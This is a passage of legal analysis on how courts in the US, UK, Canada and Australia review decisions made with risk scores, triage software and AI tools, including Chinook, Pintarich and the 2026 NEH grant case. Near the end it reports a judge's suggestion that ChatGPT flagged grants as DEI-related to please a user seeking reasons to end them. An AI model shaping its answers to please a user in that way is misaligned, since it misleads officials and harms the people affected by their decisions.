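American claimants have challenged undisclosed formulas under the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires a fair procedure before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts can treat a benefit that someone already receives, or a job protected by contract, as property. They might not extend this to a first application for a payment that the agency is free to refuse, so the cleaner could have a weaker claim in the United States than under *Lumba*.

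In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged how Idaho set their care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. An assessor recorded each person's needs, and a formula turned the answers into a budget. When budgets fell, the state did not adequately explain why. At first it also refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. The claimants obtained the formula through the litigation, and their experts found serious faults in it. For example, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of the records collected to build it.

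In 2016 a federal judge held that the budget tool produced arbitrary results and violated due process. He ordered the state to fix it, test it regularly and explain budget cuts better. Disclosure helped individuals correct their own assessments, and it also allowed experts to show that the formula itself was unreliable.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned scores that the district used as grounds for dismissing teachers. The software company SAS calculated each score by comparing the test progress of a teacher's pupils with the Texas average. SAS kept its equations and source code secret from the teachers and even from the district, which did not verify the scores. The district also told teachers that it could not correct one score alone, because it would have to rerun the whole analysis at considerable cost, which might change other teachers'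 scores.

The federal court let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check whether their scores were right. It rejected their separate claim that the scores were too irrational to use. The case then settled, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they could not verify. The ruling is therefore preliminary, but it shows that a court can object to a secret score without first finding that the score is wrong.

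In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider risk scores calculated by a secret method. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing from police and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending, which rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The company that made COMPAS would not reveal how it weighed the information behind the scores. The judge mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation, and he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison.

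The Wisconsin court found no violation of due process. Loomis could check the tool's inputs, because they came from public records and his own answers, and he could argue that the scores were wrong. But the court barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include warnings to judges that the weights are secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether the tool rates minority offenders as riskier than they are.

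The court in *Loomis* reached a different result mainly because it thought the score had played a smaller role. In Idaho the formula set the budget, and in Houston a low score could be enough to end a teacher's employment. The judge who sentenced Loomis had other reasons for the sentence and maintained that he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

That reasoning has a weakness, because Loomis could check his answers but not what the tool did with them, and a warning that the weights are secret does not show a judge how far to discount the result. The decision is also of limited help to an agency whose officers follow a score without forming their own view. The benefits officer who never opened the hospital letter would struggle to show that he had independent reasons for refusing the cleaner.

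### Trade secrets, gaming and unreadable code

Companies keep their methods secret to stop competitors from copying them, and a duty to disclose might discourage some from selling to public bodies. The Houston court accepted that SAS could protect its secrets. But it thought that if a public body uses a secret algorithm in a way that is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to stop using it, not to make the company reveal its secrets. An agency would do better to settle the matter before it buys. The contract could give it the right to publish the inputs and cut-offs, and to let independent experts examine the rest in confidence. Expert access during a lawsuit may expose errors, but comes too late for an applicant who needed the information before the decision.

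Agencies also worry that people will manipulate a system once they know how it works, which is a stronger argument for secrecy in some cases than in others. A tenant who learns that rent and income count cannot easily change either, and the council can check her bank statements. But a dishonest applicant who learns that the council looks for a particular pattern of transfers between accounts could avoid it. *Lumba* allows for compelling reasons not to publish, and whether an agency may keep such indicators secret when it sorts cases for investigation raises separate problems. But the risk that people will game one indicator would not justify hiding the whole tool. The Metropolitan Police published its rules for choosing hotspots and compiling watchlists without publishing the names on the lists.

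Most applicants could not read source code, which is the usual objection to releasing it. In a machine-learning system, the code may also reveal little without the values the model learned from its training data. Experts can make more use of it. In Houston, the teachers' expert testified that nobody could test the scores without the equations, source code, decision rules and assumptions. An applicant, however, mostly needs to know which facts counted and how much.

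A simple example shows the difference. Suppose the council's risk score is

$$s = 28 + 15a + 8m$$

where *a* is the number of times a tenant changed address in the past year and *m* is the number of months' rent she owes. The cleaner has two recorded moves and three months of arrears, so her score is 28 + 30 + 24 = 82, just above the cut-off of 80.

If the council tells her only which facts it used, she can point out that she moved once. If it also gives her the weights and the cut-off, she can see that this correction would reduce her score to 67 and might change the outcome. She can also see that her arrears, the reason she needs help, count against her. She could not challenge that part of the council's policy without knowing the weights.

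Many models have no fixed weight for each fact, because the effect of one fact depends on the others. The council could instead change one fact at a time, run the model again and tell her how the score changed. This would help her decide what to contest, though it would not reveal the whole model.

### What an agency should disclose about a model

No case in this section gives a complete list of what officials must disclose about a decision-support tool. Under *Lumba*, that depends on what the applicant needs to know to make her case. At a minimum, she should know that the tool exists and what it is for, because she cannot object to a score she doesn't know about. She also needs to know whether the score measures suspected fraud, financial need or something else, because her evidence in reply would be different for each.

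The case for disclosing inputs is almost as strong. The court in *Loomis* tolerated secret weights, but it mattered to the court that the defendant could check the information about him. An applicant cannot do this with a general list of data sources, so she should see the values recorded in her own case.

Cut-offs are similar to the £25 limit in *British Oxygen*. If a score above 80 normally leads to refusal, the council should say so in its published policy. The law on weights is less certain. *Lumba* supports disclosing them where knowing them would affect what an applicant says, as in the example above. But *Loomis* allowed a company to withhold them, and *Thompson and Carlo* suggests that English courts will not demand a full account of every judgment. An agency that cannot publish exact weights could still disclose which facts matter most and whether each counts for or against the applicant.

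*Lumba* applies most directly to instructions to staff, because the secret policy in that case reached caseworkers partly as internal guidance. The council should therefore publish the substance of any emailed instruction to officers to refuse everyone above 80, and of any written instructions to a language model about what to recommend. Instructions to a language model are usually in ordinary language, so an applicant could read them without technical help.

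An agency also needs to date what it discloses, because settings change. Holgate and Farbey recorded that the Metropolitan Police used a similarity threshold of 0.6 until June 2024, raised it to 0.62 on 11 July, and began using another setting on 25 July. A person challenging a match or a refusal needs the settings that applied on the day of the decision, so the agency must keep the old versions.

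## Can the sorting of cases before a human reads them be challenged?

A triage tool can change what happens to an application even though it does not grant or refuse it, because it affects how long the applicant waits, how closely an officer examines her documents and what the officer expects to find in them. In the invented case, the council's software sent the cleaner's file to a slow queue and marked it high-risk before anyone had read it. An officer who opens such a file will probably look harder for faults, and most files contain a few. A gap in a bank statement that nobody would notice in a routine file may become the reason for a refusal.

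Courts find this sorting hard to review because they usually examine a decision that someone made and gave reasons for. A case's place in a queue often has no named decision-maker and no stated reasons.

### A traffic light for visa applications

The Home Office's visa streaming tool rated each application red, amber or green according to how much scrutiny it should get, according to a description by the legal writer Rafe Jennings that Daly relies on in *Algorithms, Administrative Law and Administrative Justice*. Nationality mattered a great deal, because the Home Office kept a list of suspect nationalities and the tool gave some nationalities a red rating. Caseworkers spent more time on red applications and, if they approved one, had to justify the decision to a more senior officer. About 99.5 per cent of green applications succeeded, compared with 48.59 per cent of red ones.

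The tool's earlier ratings also influenced its later ones. The Home Office counted a refusal as an "adverse event", and adverse events helped determine which nationalities went on the list. Red ratings led to more refusals, which kept the same nationalities on the list and produced more red ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen even if two groups are identical. Suppose countries A and B each send 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 do not qualify. The tool rates everyone from A green, and officers skim those files and refuse 5 of the 100. It rates everyone from B red, and officers search those files, refusing 60 of the 100 but also 40 people who do qualify. The department's records show 5 refusals for A and 100 for B, so B looks twenty times as risky and stays on the list.

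The gap in success rates does not prove that the tool caused refusals, because a tool that was good at spotting weak applications would also produce a large gap. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to compare similar applications that received different ratings, or have officers decide a sample without seeing the rating.

The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a British charity, challenged the tool with help from Foxglove, a group that brings legal cases about technology. They argued that the tool discriminated by nationality, contrary to the Equality Act 2010, and that the feedback made it irrational. The Home Office withdrew the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled, so the claim set no precedent. Because the claim targeted the sorting rules, it did not depend on finding a mistake in any one refusal.

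Daly contrasts the tool with a Canadian system for some visitor visas, in which software approved eligibility for the simplest applications and sent the rest to officers, labelled by complexity. He saw no obvious trigger for confirmation bias, because a complex application is not necessarily a bad one, but thought the system could be open to challenge if the label affected how closely officers examined applications. That risk seems real, because an officer in such a system knows that the software approved none of the files she receives. Canada's immigration department also uses machine learning to detect risk and to pick out "low-risk" files for faster review, according to Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*. An officer may infer that the other files carry more risk.

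### What Chinook does

Most of the litigation in Canada has concerned a simpler tool called Chinook. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) developed this software, which is based on Microsoft Excel, in 2018 to handle a growing number of applications for temporary visas and permits. The department's main case system spreads an application over several screens. Chinook puts details such as age and marital status in columns so that an officer can work through applications more quickly. Another module provides ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

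IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, describes Chinook as a display tool that contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Officers can still open the documents an applicant sent. The briefing estimates that Chinook increased efficiency by 18 to 30 per cent, based on a sample of overseas offices in December 2020.

Chinook is therefore mainly a tool for summarising and drafting, but one feature resembles triage. Officers can enter "indicators", which are keywords that alert colleagues to a trend or a concern. Some help the applicant, for instance by marking a trip to a wedding as urgent, and others warn of risk. The department will not release particular keywords because it thinks they could help people commit fraud. It also does not keep overall statistics on how indicators are used.

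Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Green (2026), in *AI on trial*, that the way the Chinook spreadsheet presents information may affect an officer's decision, and that its drafting certainly has an impact.

### Haghshenas: an officer made the decision

Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian entrepreneur, applied in October 2021 for a permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada. An officer in Ankara refused the application five months later. The business plan forecast a profit of more than $540,000 in the first year but contained no evidence of clients or contracts. The officer also doubted that Haghshenas would leave Canada when his permit ended.

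In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Haghshenas argued that the decision had been made by Chinook, which he described as artificial intelligence. He questioned the tool's reliability and said that no decision made with it could be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. But the evidence showed that a visa officer had made the decision. Justice Brown accepted that artificial intelligence had "assembled" the input, though the department denies this, but he considered it irrelevant. He said a court should ask whether the decision was reasonable on the record, and that doing otherwise "would elevate process over substance". The delay was not a ground for review either, and Haghshenas lost.

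The remark about process goes too far if taken literally. Fairness is a requirement about process, so an official who refuses to hear an applicant acts unlawfully even if the decision makes sense. The department nevertheless told the parliamentary committee that *Haghshenas* had made an officer's use of Chinook irrelevant. Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, read the case more narrowly and more plausibly. They take it to mean that a general objection to the tool is not enough, and that the applicant must connect the objection to a specific error, such as a failure to consider important evidence.

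In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had caused the officer to miss a key consideration. In *Khosravi* (2023), the court set aside a refusal because the officer had not engaged with a student's explanation of her study plan. Justice Grammond did not find that Chinook caused the error, but he warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a "truncated view" of the application.

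### Mehrara: a win that left the software alone

Fatemah Mehrara, a chemical engineer from Iran, had run a production workshop that stopped operating during the pandemic. She wanted to do a master's degree in management in Canada, then start a similar business in Iran. Her young son would travel with her, and her husband would stay behind. The officer refused both applications and recorded in the file notes that she had processed them "with the assistance of Chinook 3+".

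In the Federal Court's *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Battista set the refusals aside because the reasons did not fit the evidence. The officer thought that travelling with a child weakened Mehrara's ties to Iran, but did not explain why leaving her husband there did not strengthen them. The officer also could not see a "logical progression" from Mehrara's career to the course, although the study plan described one in detail.

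Mehrara's lawyers made a much more ambitious case about Chinook. They filed 1,105 pages of evidence from Will Tao, an immigration lawyer who studies the department's technology, and argued that the software had fettered the officer's discretion. In support, they noted that the officer had not produced the user manuals and that her written evidence closely resembled another officer's, and they calculated that she had too little time to read the file.

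The judge called this speculative. The missing manuals did not show whether the official could decide independently. The government's lawyers might have suggested the similar wording. The calculation of the official's reading time depended on untested assumptions that the department disputed.

He also refused to drop the presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. Mehrara had argued that it should not apply to files processed with Chinook, because an officer who reads a summary may never see the rest of the file. The presumption did her little harm, because an applicant can rebut it by pointing to important evidence missing from the officer's reasons, and she had done so. Courts have started this kind of review from the official's reasons since the Supreme Court of Canada's 2019 *Vavilov* judgment.

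Mehrara's complaint about fairness concerned the record, the documents on which the court reviewed the decision. The record omitted the officer's working notes in Chinook, any risk indicators and the spreadsheet itself. The department deletes this material every day, so a request for it would have produced nothing. In two earlier cases that she might have relied on, the missing documents were the applicant's own evidence, and nobody could confirm that the official had received it. In Mehrara's case, the department had generated the missing material. Justice Battista treated its absence as a possible obstacle to the court's review, not as unfairness by the visa office.

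The department must supply documents that are relevant, and relevance depends on what the applicant is complaining about. Mehrara's application was essentially about a mismatch between her evidence and the officer's reasons, which the court could judge by reading both. The three items failed for somewhat different reasons:

- Working notes were temporary reminders that an officer made before reaching a decision. The judge thought an officer's passing thoughts "only marginally relevant, if relevant at all", when final reasons existed.
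- Risk indicators were irrelevant because the file had none. The case system showed "N/A" in that field, and the officer testified that she did not know what the indicators were.
- The spreadsheet only gathered together the notes, the indicators and information already in the main case system.

The "N/A" is much better evidence than the officer's testimony. If an indicator sends a file to a slower queue or to an investigator, it can affect the application even if the final officer doesn't understand it. Tao's evidence described a separate program that scans incoming applications for patterns linked to past fraud and other problems, and passes its results to a risk assessment officer. That officer may order an investigation, and its results go to the person deciding the application. The judge accepted that bias or improper considerations could enter this way, but noted evidence of a "firewall"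 between the program and the indicators in Chinook.

The ruling on relevance also requires later applicants to show that the software's output bears on the error they allege before they can obtain it, and they may be unable to show this without seeing the output. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision making* recounts that in *Ocran* (2022) the Federal Court left the problem of missing spreadsheets for a later case. *Mehrara* resolved it only for a file without risk indicators. The judge warned that the record might be incomplete in other cases, particularly where indicators were present, and that daily deletion "may not reflect best practice".

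Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to learn how a government uses technology, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead. Access requests have limits, since the department withholds its risk keywords from them too.

### Pjetracaj and the judgments since

Pal Pjetracaj, from Albania, applied for a visa to visit his eldest son and first grandchild in Canada. An officer refused the application, noting that Pjetracaj's account had received $10,000 the day before the bank issued his statement, and that he had only a one-year employment contract. In *Pjetracaj v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), he argued before the Federal Court that the officer had delegated the decision to Chinook.

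His evidence was a few pages from a paper on AI in immigration, which government lawyers and policy analysts had presented at a 2019 event for lawyers. Justice Go refused to admit it. The pages appeared to describe a pilot project for applicants from China and India rather than Chinook, and according to them, the system made no automatic refusals. His lawyer did not pursue the delegation argument at the hearing. The file notes showed that the officer had used Chinook, but nothing showed that Chinook had made the decision, and the reasons referred to specific documents.

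Justice Go summarised earlier cases as holding that using Chinook does not raise a legal problem "in itself and without clear evidence". Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that a new and demanding standard of proof may be developing. The judgment offers limited support for that, because Pjetracaj had no admissible evidence of delegation and would have lost under any standard. But if courts do start to require clear evidence, applicants will find it very hard to get if the department deletes the software's output every day.

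The next applicant to blame Chinook won his case on other grounds. In the Federal Court's *Ilyas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2025), a Pakistani businessman pointed out that three entries in his file all carried the time 4:47:48 pm, and argued that no human had been involved. Justice Thorne found no evidence that Chinook alone had made the decision, and noted that the file gave an officer's identification number. Identical times may show only when a system saved the entries. The judge set the refusal aside because the officer had called the business purpose "insufficiently substantiated" without explaining why.

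The 2026 judgments have not changed this approach. Yazdani (2026), in *The Federal Court’s dismissal of repetitive challenges to C-11 work permit refusals*, reports that in January the court rejected an entrepreneur's claim of "mass refusal" and confirmed that applicants for temporary visas and permits are owed little procedural fairness. In mid-2026, Law360 Canada found that courts were still upholding assisted processing where a human officer remained responsible for the decision.

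The Federal Court's February judgment in *Ferreria v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2026) may help people whose applications fail at the sorting stage, though the case did not involve Chinook. Glorilenn Ferreria had been invited to sponsor her parents, who live in the Philippines, for permanent residence. The department returned her application because her father's CV was "incomplete", and at first told the court that this was not a refusal and so could not be reviewed. Justice Thorne followed a similar 2025 case and held that the return could be reviewed, because it affected her statutory right to apply and made her lose the invitation at a time when the programme was closed. He also found the return unreasonable because nobody had explained what was missing from the CV.

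On that reasoning, an applicant could challenge software that rejects her form as incomplete, even though no one has considered whether she deserves a visa. Being sorted into a slow queue is harder to challenge. Canadian courts will not review conduct that does not affect legal rights, impose obligations or cause prejudice, and a department would argue that an applicant who is still waiting has lost nothing yet.

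The Chinook cases may also be a poor guide to newer software. Justice Battista relied on evidence that Chinook, "at least in its current iteration", did not rework or characterise an applicant's evidence. A language model does so when it summarises a file. The Jamaica Gleaner (2026) described a biomedical researcher whose refusal letter listed job duties that she had never performed or mentioned in her application. The department disclosed in the letter that it had used generative AI, and said that an officer had verified the content. Unlike Mehrara and Pjetracaj, an applicant with such a letter has a specific error that she may be able to trace to the software.

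### Staff who filtered requests for a minister

The High Court of Australia took a stricter view of sorting in *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023), where civil servants sorted the cases. Under the Migration Act, the minister can replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant if he thinks this is in the public interest. Only the minister personally may use the power, and he has no duty even to consider using it.

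Many people ask the minister to intervene in their cases. In 2016 the minister instructed his department to refer cases with "unique or exceptional circumstances" to him and to close most of the others without showing them to him. Officials assessed requests from Martin Davis and another long-term resident, decided that neither met the test, and did not refer them to the minister.

A majority of the court held that the officials had exceeded the limits of executive power. To decide whether circumstances were exceptional enough, they had to make much the same judgment about the public interest that Parliament had reserved for the minister. The government argued, reasonably, that if the minister could ignore every request, nobody could complain that he had ignored some. The majority rejected this argument because the minister could decline to consider requests, but could not let someone else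 make that judgment for him.

The leading judgment did not rule out more mechanical sorting. A minister may personally decide not to consider a certain class of request and let officials identify the requests that belong to it, such as repeat requests that contain no new information.

*Davis* would apply to software that did what those officials did. Suppose the department trained a model on past requests to predict which ones a minister would grant, and closed those with low scores. The government might argue that a score below 0.1 is an objective criterion, but the score would be a prediction about the public interest, and the minister would not have considered the public interest in any closed case. Replacing the officials with a model would, if anything, weaken the government's position, since a court could not treat the model as exercising judgment on the minister's behalf.

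Most triage tools differ from that example in at least one important way. The visa streaming tool sent every application to a caseworker, so it did not finally dispose of any. Visa officers and council benefits officers also usually hold their powers as members of a large staff, whereas the Australian Act named one person. *Davis* therefore gives the cleaner little help in challenging her five weeks in the slow queue. It would be more useful to her if the council's software closed her file automatically, particularly if the statute required a named official to decide whether she needed help.

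### Is it enough to review the final decision?

Courts have good reasons to wait for the final decision. Every busy office sorts its work, and judges could not supervise every queue. Many people whose cases are sorted for slower handling eventually get what they asked for. Sorting can also spare people unnecessary checks. Daly points out that algorithms British councils used to flag benefit claims as high-risk may also have cleared claimants whom an officer would otherwise have investigated and delayed. About twenty councils had stopped using such algorithms by 2020, however, and one had found that its system often flagged low-risk claims. Mehrara and Ilyas also both won without proving anything about Chinook.

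They won because their officers gave bad reasons. Review of the final decision works much less well when closer scrutiny produces good reasons for refusal. Suppose two visa applicants have the same unexplained deposit in their bank accounts. An officer spends three minutes on the green file and misses the deposit, then spends twenty on the red file and refuses the applicant because of it. The refusal may be reasonable, but the two applicants were treated unequally, and a court that reads only one file and one set of reasons cannot see that.

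Delay causes a similar problem. If the council pays the cleaner after five weeks, she has no refusal to challenge, although she may already have lost her flat. Even an applicant who wins may face the same process again, because a court that sends a case back for a new decision normally leaves the office's methods unchanged. A lawyer told the Canadian radio station CJME that after his client, an Afghan refugee, won a judicial review, the department refused him again with reasons copied from the first decision. Nothing suggests that software did the copying.

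A claimant who objects to unequal scrutiny needs to challenge the sorting rules, and British law gives her some ways to do this. Equality law covers how a public body treats people as well as whom it finally refuses, so it can reach a rule that sends certain nationalities for extra checks. The duty to publish in *Lumba* may apply if the sorting criteria also inform the final decision, as they did when a red rating made approval harder. If officers refuse everyone with a red rating, the agency has fettered their discretion, whatever it calls the tool. A queue that causes only delay is harder to challenge, unless the wait becomes unreasonably long or the public body has no rational basis for choosing who must wait.

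## Who made the decision, and what must they know about the tool?

If a legislature gives a power to a particular official or body, a decision by anyone else is normally unlawful, even if it is sensible. An official who signs whatever the software proposes may have handed over the decision without saying so.

### Officials who act for a minister

A large government department could not function if the rule were applied literally, because statutes give thousands of powers to "the minister". The Court of Appeal addressed this in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). A civil servant had requisitioned a food factory during the Second World War, and its owners objected that the responsible minister had never looked at the matter. Lord Greene replied that no minister could attend personally to so many functions. When a responsible official acts under the minister's authority, the law treats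 the official's decision as the minister's own.

It is doubtful whether this exception covers software. Lord Greene relied on the minister's duty to answer to Parliament, including for leaving an important matter to someone too junior. A minister can also answer for a bad computer system, so a court might treat the software as an instrument through which the department acts. That is easy to accept when a program adds up pension contributions, but harder when the statute calls for judgment, because *Carltona* allows one person's judgment to stand for another's but still requires judgment.

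Parliament has sometimes legislated expressly on whether a computer can make a decision. The Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make certain benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. One could infer that computers cannot make such decisions without statutory authority, although Parliament may only have wanted to remove doubt.

Councils rely on legislation instead of *Carltona*. The Local Government Act 1972 lets a council delegate most functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, and that list does not include software. The council in the invented case therefore needs its benefits officer to make the decision himself. If he does, it does not matter whether the law allows delegation to a machine.

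### Taking advice and obeying it

A company called Lavender wanted to dig sand and gravel from good farmland in Surrey. The local planning authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the Minister of Housing and Local Government. The Minister of Agriculture opposed the plan, and the Minister of Housing dismissed the appeal, explaining that his policy was to release such land for mineral working only if the Minister of Agriculture was not opposed.

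In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), the High Court quashed the housing minister's decision on an appeal because his policy let an objection from the agriculture minister determine the outcome. The housing minister could ask for his colleague's opinion and give it great weight, but Parliament had given him the power to decide, and the agriculture minister had in effect used it.

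A council would make the same mistake if it told its officers to refuse any tenant whom the software had not cleared. The difference is that nobody behind the software would be exercising judgment on the cleaner's case. A data scientist at the vendor may have chosen the cut-off a year earlier, without knowing anything about her.

The case in *Lavender* was easy to prove because the minister's letter gave the reason for his decision. A benefits officer is unlikely to write that he refused a claim because the software recommended it, particularly if the software also drafts the letter. A court would have to work out from other evidence whether he could have disagreed with the recommendation and whether he ever considered doing so.

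### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Both cases assume that somebody made a decision. The Australian tax office argued in *Pintarich* that its own letter did not contain one.

The office had assessed Mr Pintarich for about A$1.1 million, including some $300,000 in interest, according to the journal article *‘It is a bad look’*. He asked the office to cancel the interest, which it had discretion to do. In December 2014 he received a computer-generated letter with a Deputy Commissioner's name printed at the bottom but no signature. It appeared to say that a payment of about $839,000 would settle the whole debt.

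An officer had produced the letter by entering information into a "template bulk issue letter". Primerus reports that the officer did not read it before it was sent and could not explain how the crucial words got into it. Pintarich paid $839,115.43 on 30 January 2015. The office then told him that it was still considering his request. It later cancelled part of the interest because of its own delay, but left the rest in place.

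Pintarich argued that the office had already used its discretion in his favour and could not use it again. The first judge disagreed. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018), he found no sign in the letter or the surrounding circumstances that an authorised officer had deliberated about the interest.

In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three appeal judges agreed with the Deputy Commissioner. In their view, someone makes a decision by reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but it did not express a conclusion that anyone had reached.

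Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the way agencies now make them, since a complex decision may involve no human mental process. He was also concerned that nobody could safely rely on an agency's letters if it could send out what looks like a decision and later deny that it was one by pointing to what its officer was thinking. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018.

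The majority's test protected the tax office in this case, although it seems to protect people from unthinking officials. It also gives an agency an incentive not to have officers read generated letters before sending them, because a letter is harder to disown once an officer has read it.

An English court would probably find that the benefits officer made a decision when he refused the cleaner, and then ask whether he made it lawfully. She could cite *Pintarich* to argue that her refusal was not a decision either, so the council must still decide her application. That argument is weaker in her case because the tax officer had not meant to decide anything about the interest, whereas the benefits officer clicked "approve" intending to refuse her.

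### How more than 1,400 grants ended

A 2026 American case raises the same problems on a much larger scale. The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, books, archives and museums. Congress gave its chairperson the power to award grants, but the chairperson must normally wait for a recommendation from a council of 26 private citizens. Expert panels and staff review applications before the council does. The agency had very rarely ended a grant early, and one official who had worked there for about twenty years could recall only a couple of examples.

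In early April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, within three days. Scholarly associations and authors sued. Judge McMahon (2026) described how the government ended the grants in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

President Trump had ordered agencies to end spending on "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI). NEH staff rated the grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "N/A" for their connection to DEI and related subjects. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a body in the president's executive office, met NEH's leaders. Neither man had worked in government before or had experience awarding grants.

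Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then used ChatGPT to find reasons for ending grants that the staff had marked "N/A". For each one, he pasted in a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to begin with yes or no and give an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications.

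Whether a project "relates at all" to DEI is a very broad test, and ChatGPT classified a great many projects as meeting it. One was the restoration of the oldest building in Albany, a Dutch colonial house, on the grounds that this would celebrate Dutch colonial culture. Another was a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes. ChatGPT labeled a discussion series about Chinese American veterans as DEI but did not give that label to one for veterans in West Texas.

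Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets from which he compiled the final lists. Michael McDonald, the acting chairman, received those lists but did not know that ChatGPT had written the explanations. He later testified that he did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. On 1 April he asked Fox to spare projects whose explanation showed no DEI component, but added, "as you’ve made clear, it’s your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Their cancellation lists contained about 1,477 grants, and only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

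DOGE staff drafted the termination notices and typed McDonald's signature on them, and Fox sent them from an email account outside the agency. The notices did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. They told recipients that their grants no longer served the agency's needs and priorities.

### What the court decided

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients on three grounds. The table shows how far each depended on ChatGPT.

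| Ground | What the judge found | How much ChatGPT mattered |
|---|---|---|
| No legal authority | DOGE chose which grants to end, although Congress had given it no power over them. | Very little. DOGE would have lacked the power if its staff had read every application. |
| Freedom of speech (First Amendment) | Officials ended grants because they associated them with DEI views or with the Biden administration. | ChatGPT supplied many of the DEI labels, but officials also ended grants that had no such label. |
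| Equal protection (Fifth Amendment) | Officials selected projects by race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation. | ChatGPT's explanations were important evidence, but so was Fox's own list of search words. |

The ruling on authority is the closest to *Lavender*. The government argued that DOGE had only advised, and McDonald testified that he "was the final decider". The judge rejected this and called McDonald's signature "a fig leaf". McDonald had tried to save some grants and failed, and he could not explain why some survived when similar ones did not. Two NEH officials had also told recipients in writing that DOGE, not the agency, had ended their awards.

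The constitutional rulings concern the reasons for ending the grants. The government may choose what to say itself, but McMahon found that NEH grants support other people's speech, so officials could not end them out of dislike for the views expressed. Equal protection required the government to have a very strong justification for using race or religion to choose which grants to end, and it made no serious attempt to offer one. She thought the choice would have failed even the most lenient test, because a project's focus on Black or Jewish history does not show whether it has merit or is wasteful.

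The judge did not decide whether the terminations were also "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act. That claim included the complaint most relevant to decision support, that nobody had considered the grants individually. Recent US Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on her power to hear the claim, and the recipients had already won on other grounds. The case therefore sets no precedent requiring officials to read a file before they act on an AI recommendation.

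She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds, but did not order it to pay any money. ACLS, one of the associations that sued, reported that the government appealed on 6 July 2026 and had to comply with the ruling in the meantime. The associations have a separate appeal, which ACLS (2026) says concerns the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

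### "It wasn't me; it was ChatGPT"

The government also argued that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government could identify one grant he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. He also defended several of its answers in his testimony.

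She held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they are "the Government’s own for constitutional purposes". She needed this point to reject the government's defence, so it is more than a passing remark. The holding covers only classifications that officials adopt and does not forbid them to use ChatGPT.

Her comment on why ChatGPT said yes so often carries less weight. She thought it might have inferred that Fox wanted reasons to end grants and supplied them to please him. That is plausible, since language models tend to go along with what a user seems to want, but nobody tested it, for example by running the same descriptions through a neutrally worded prompt and comparing the answers. The vague question alone may explain much of the result.

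*Pintarich* and the NEH case conflict less than they seem to, because the courts faced different legal questions. The Australian tax office was not held to the words its system had produced, while the American government was. But the Australian judges had to decide whether the office had used its discretion at all, whereas nobody doubted that the American grants had ended. The American approach is still fairer to the people affected, because an agency that chooses a system, sets it up and sends out its output is much better able to prevent mistakes than the person who receives the letter.

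The NEH case also shows that finding out who made a decision can depend on access to the documents. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record, and none of them revealed the use of ChatGPT. After the judge found the record incomplete and ordered the government to add to it, the government produced about 3,700 more. Without them, the recipients would have had little evidence that anyone other than McDonald, whose name was on the letter, had made the choice.

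### The duty to find out

McDonald could not judge how much to trust the explanations because he did not know where they came from. The benefits officer knows that software produced the cleaner's score, but he may know nothing else about it. The English legal doctrine on decisions made with too little information comes from a dispute over schools.

In 1976 a newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, dropped its predecessor's plan to replace its grammar schools with comprehensives. It had only a few months to select pupils for the grammar schools, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the old plan, using a power he had only if the council was acting unreasonably.

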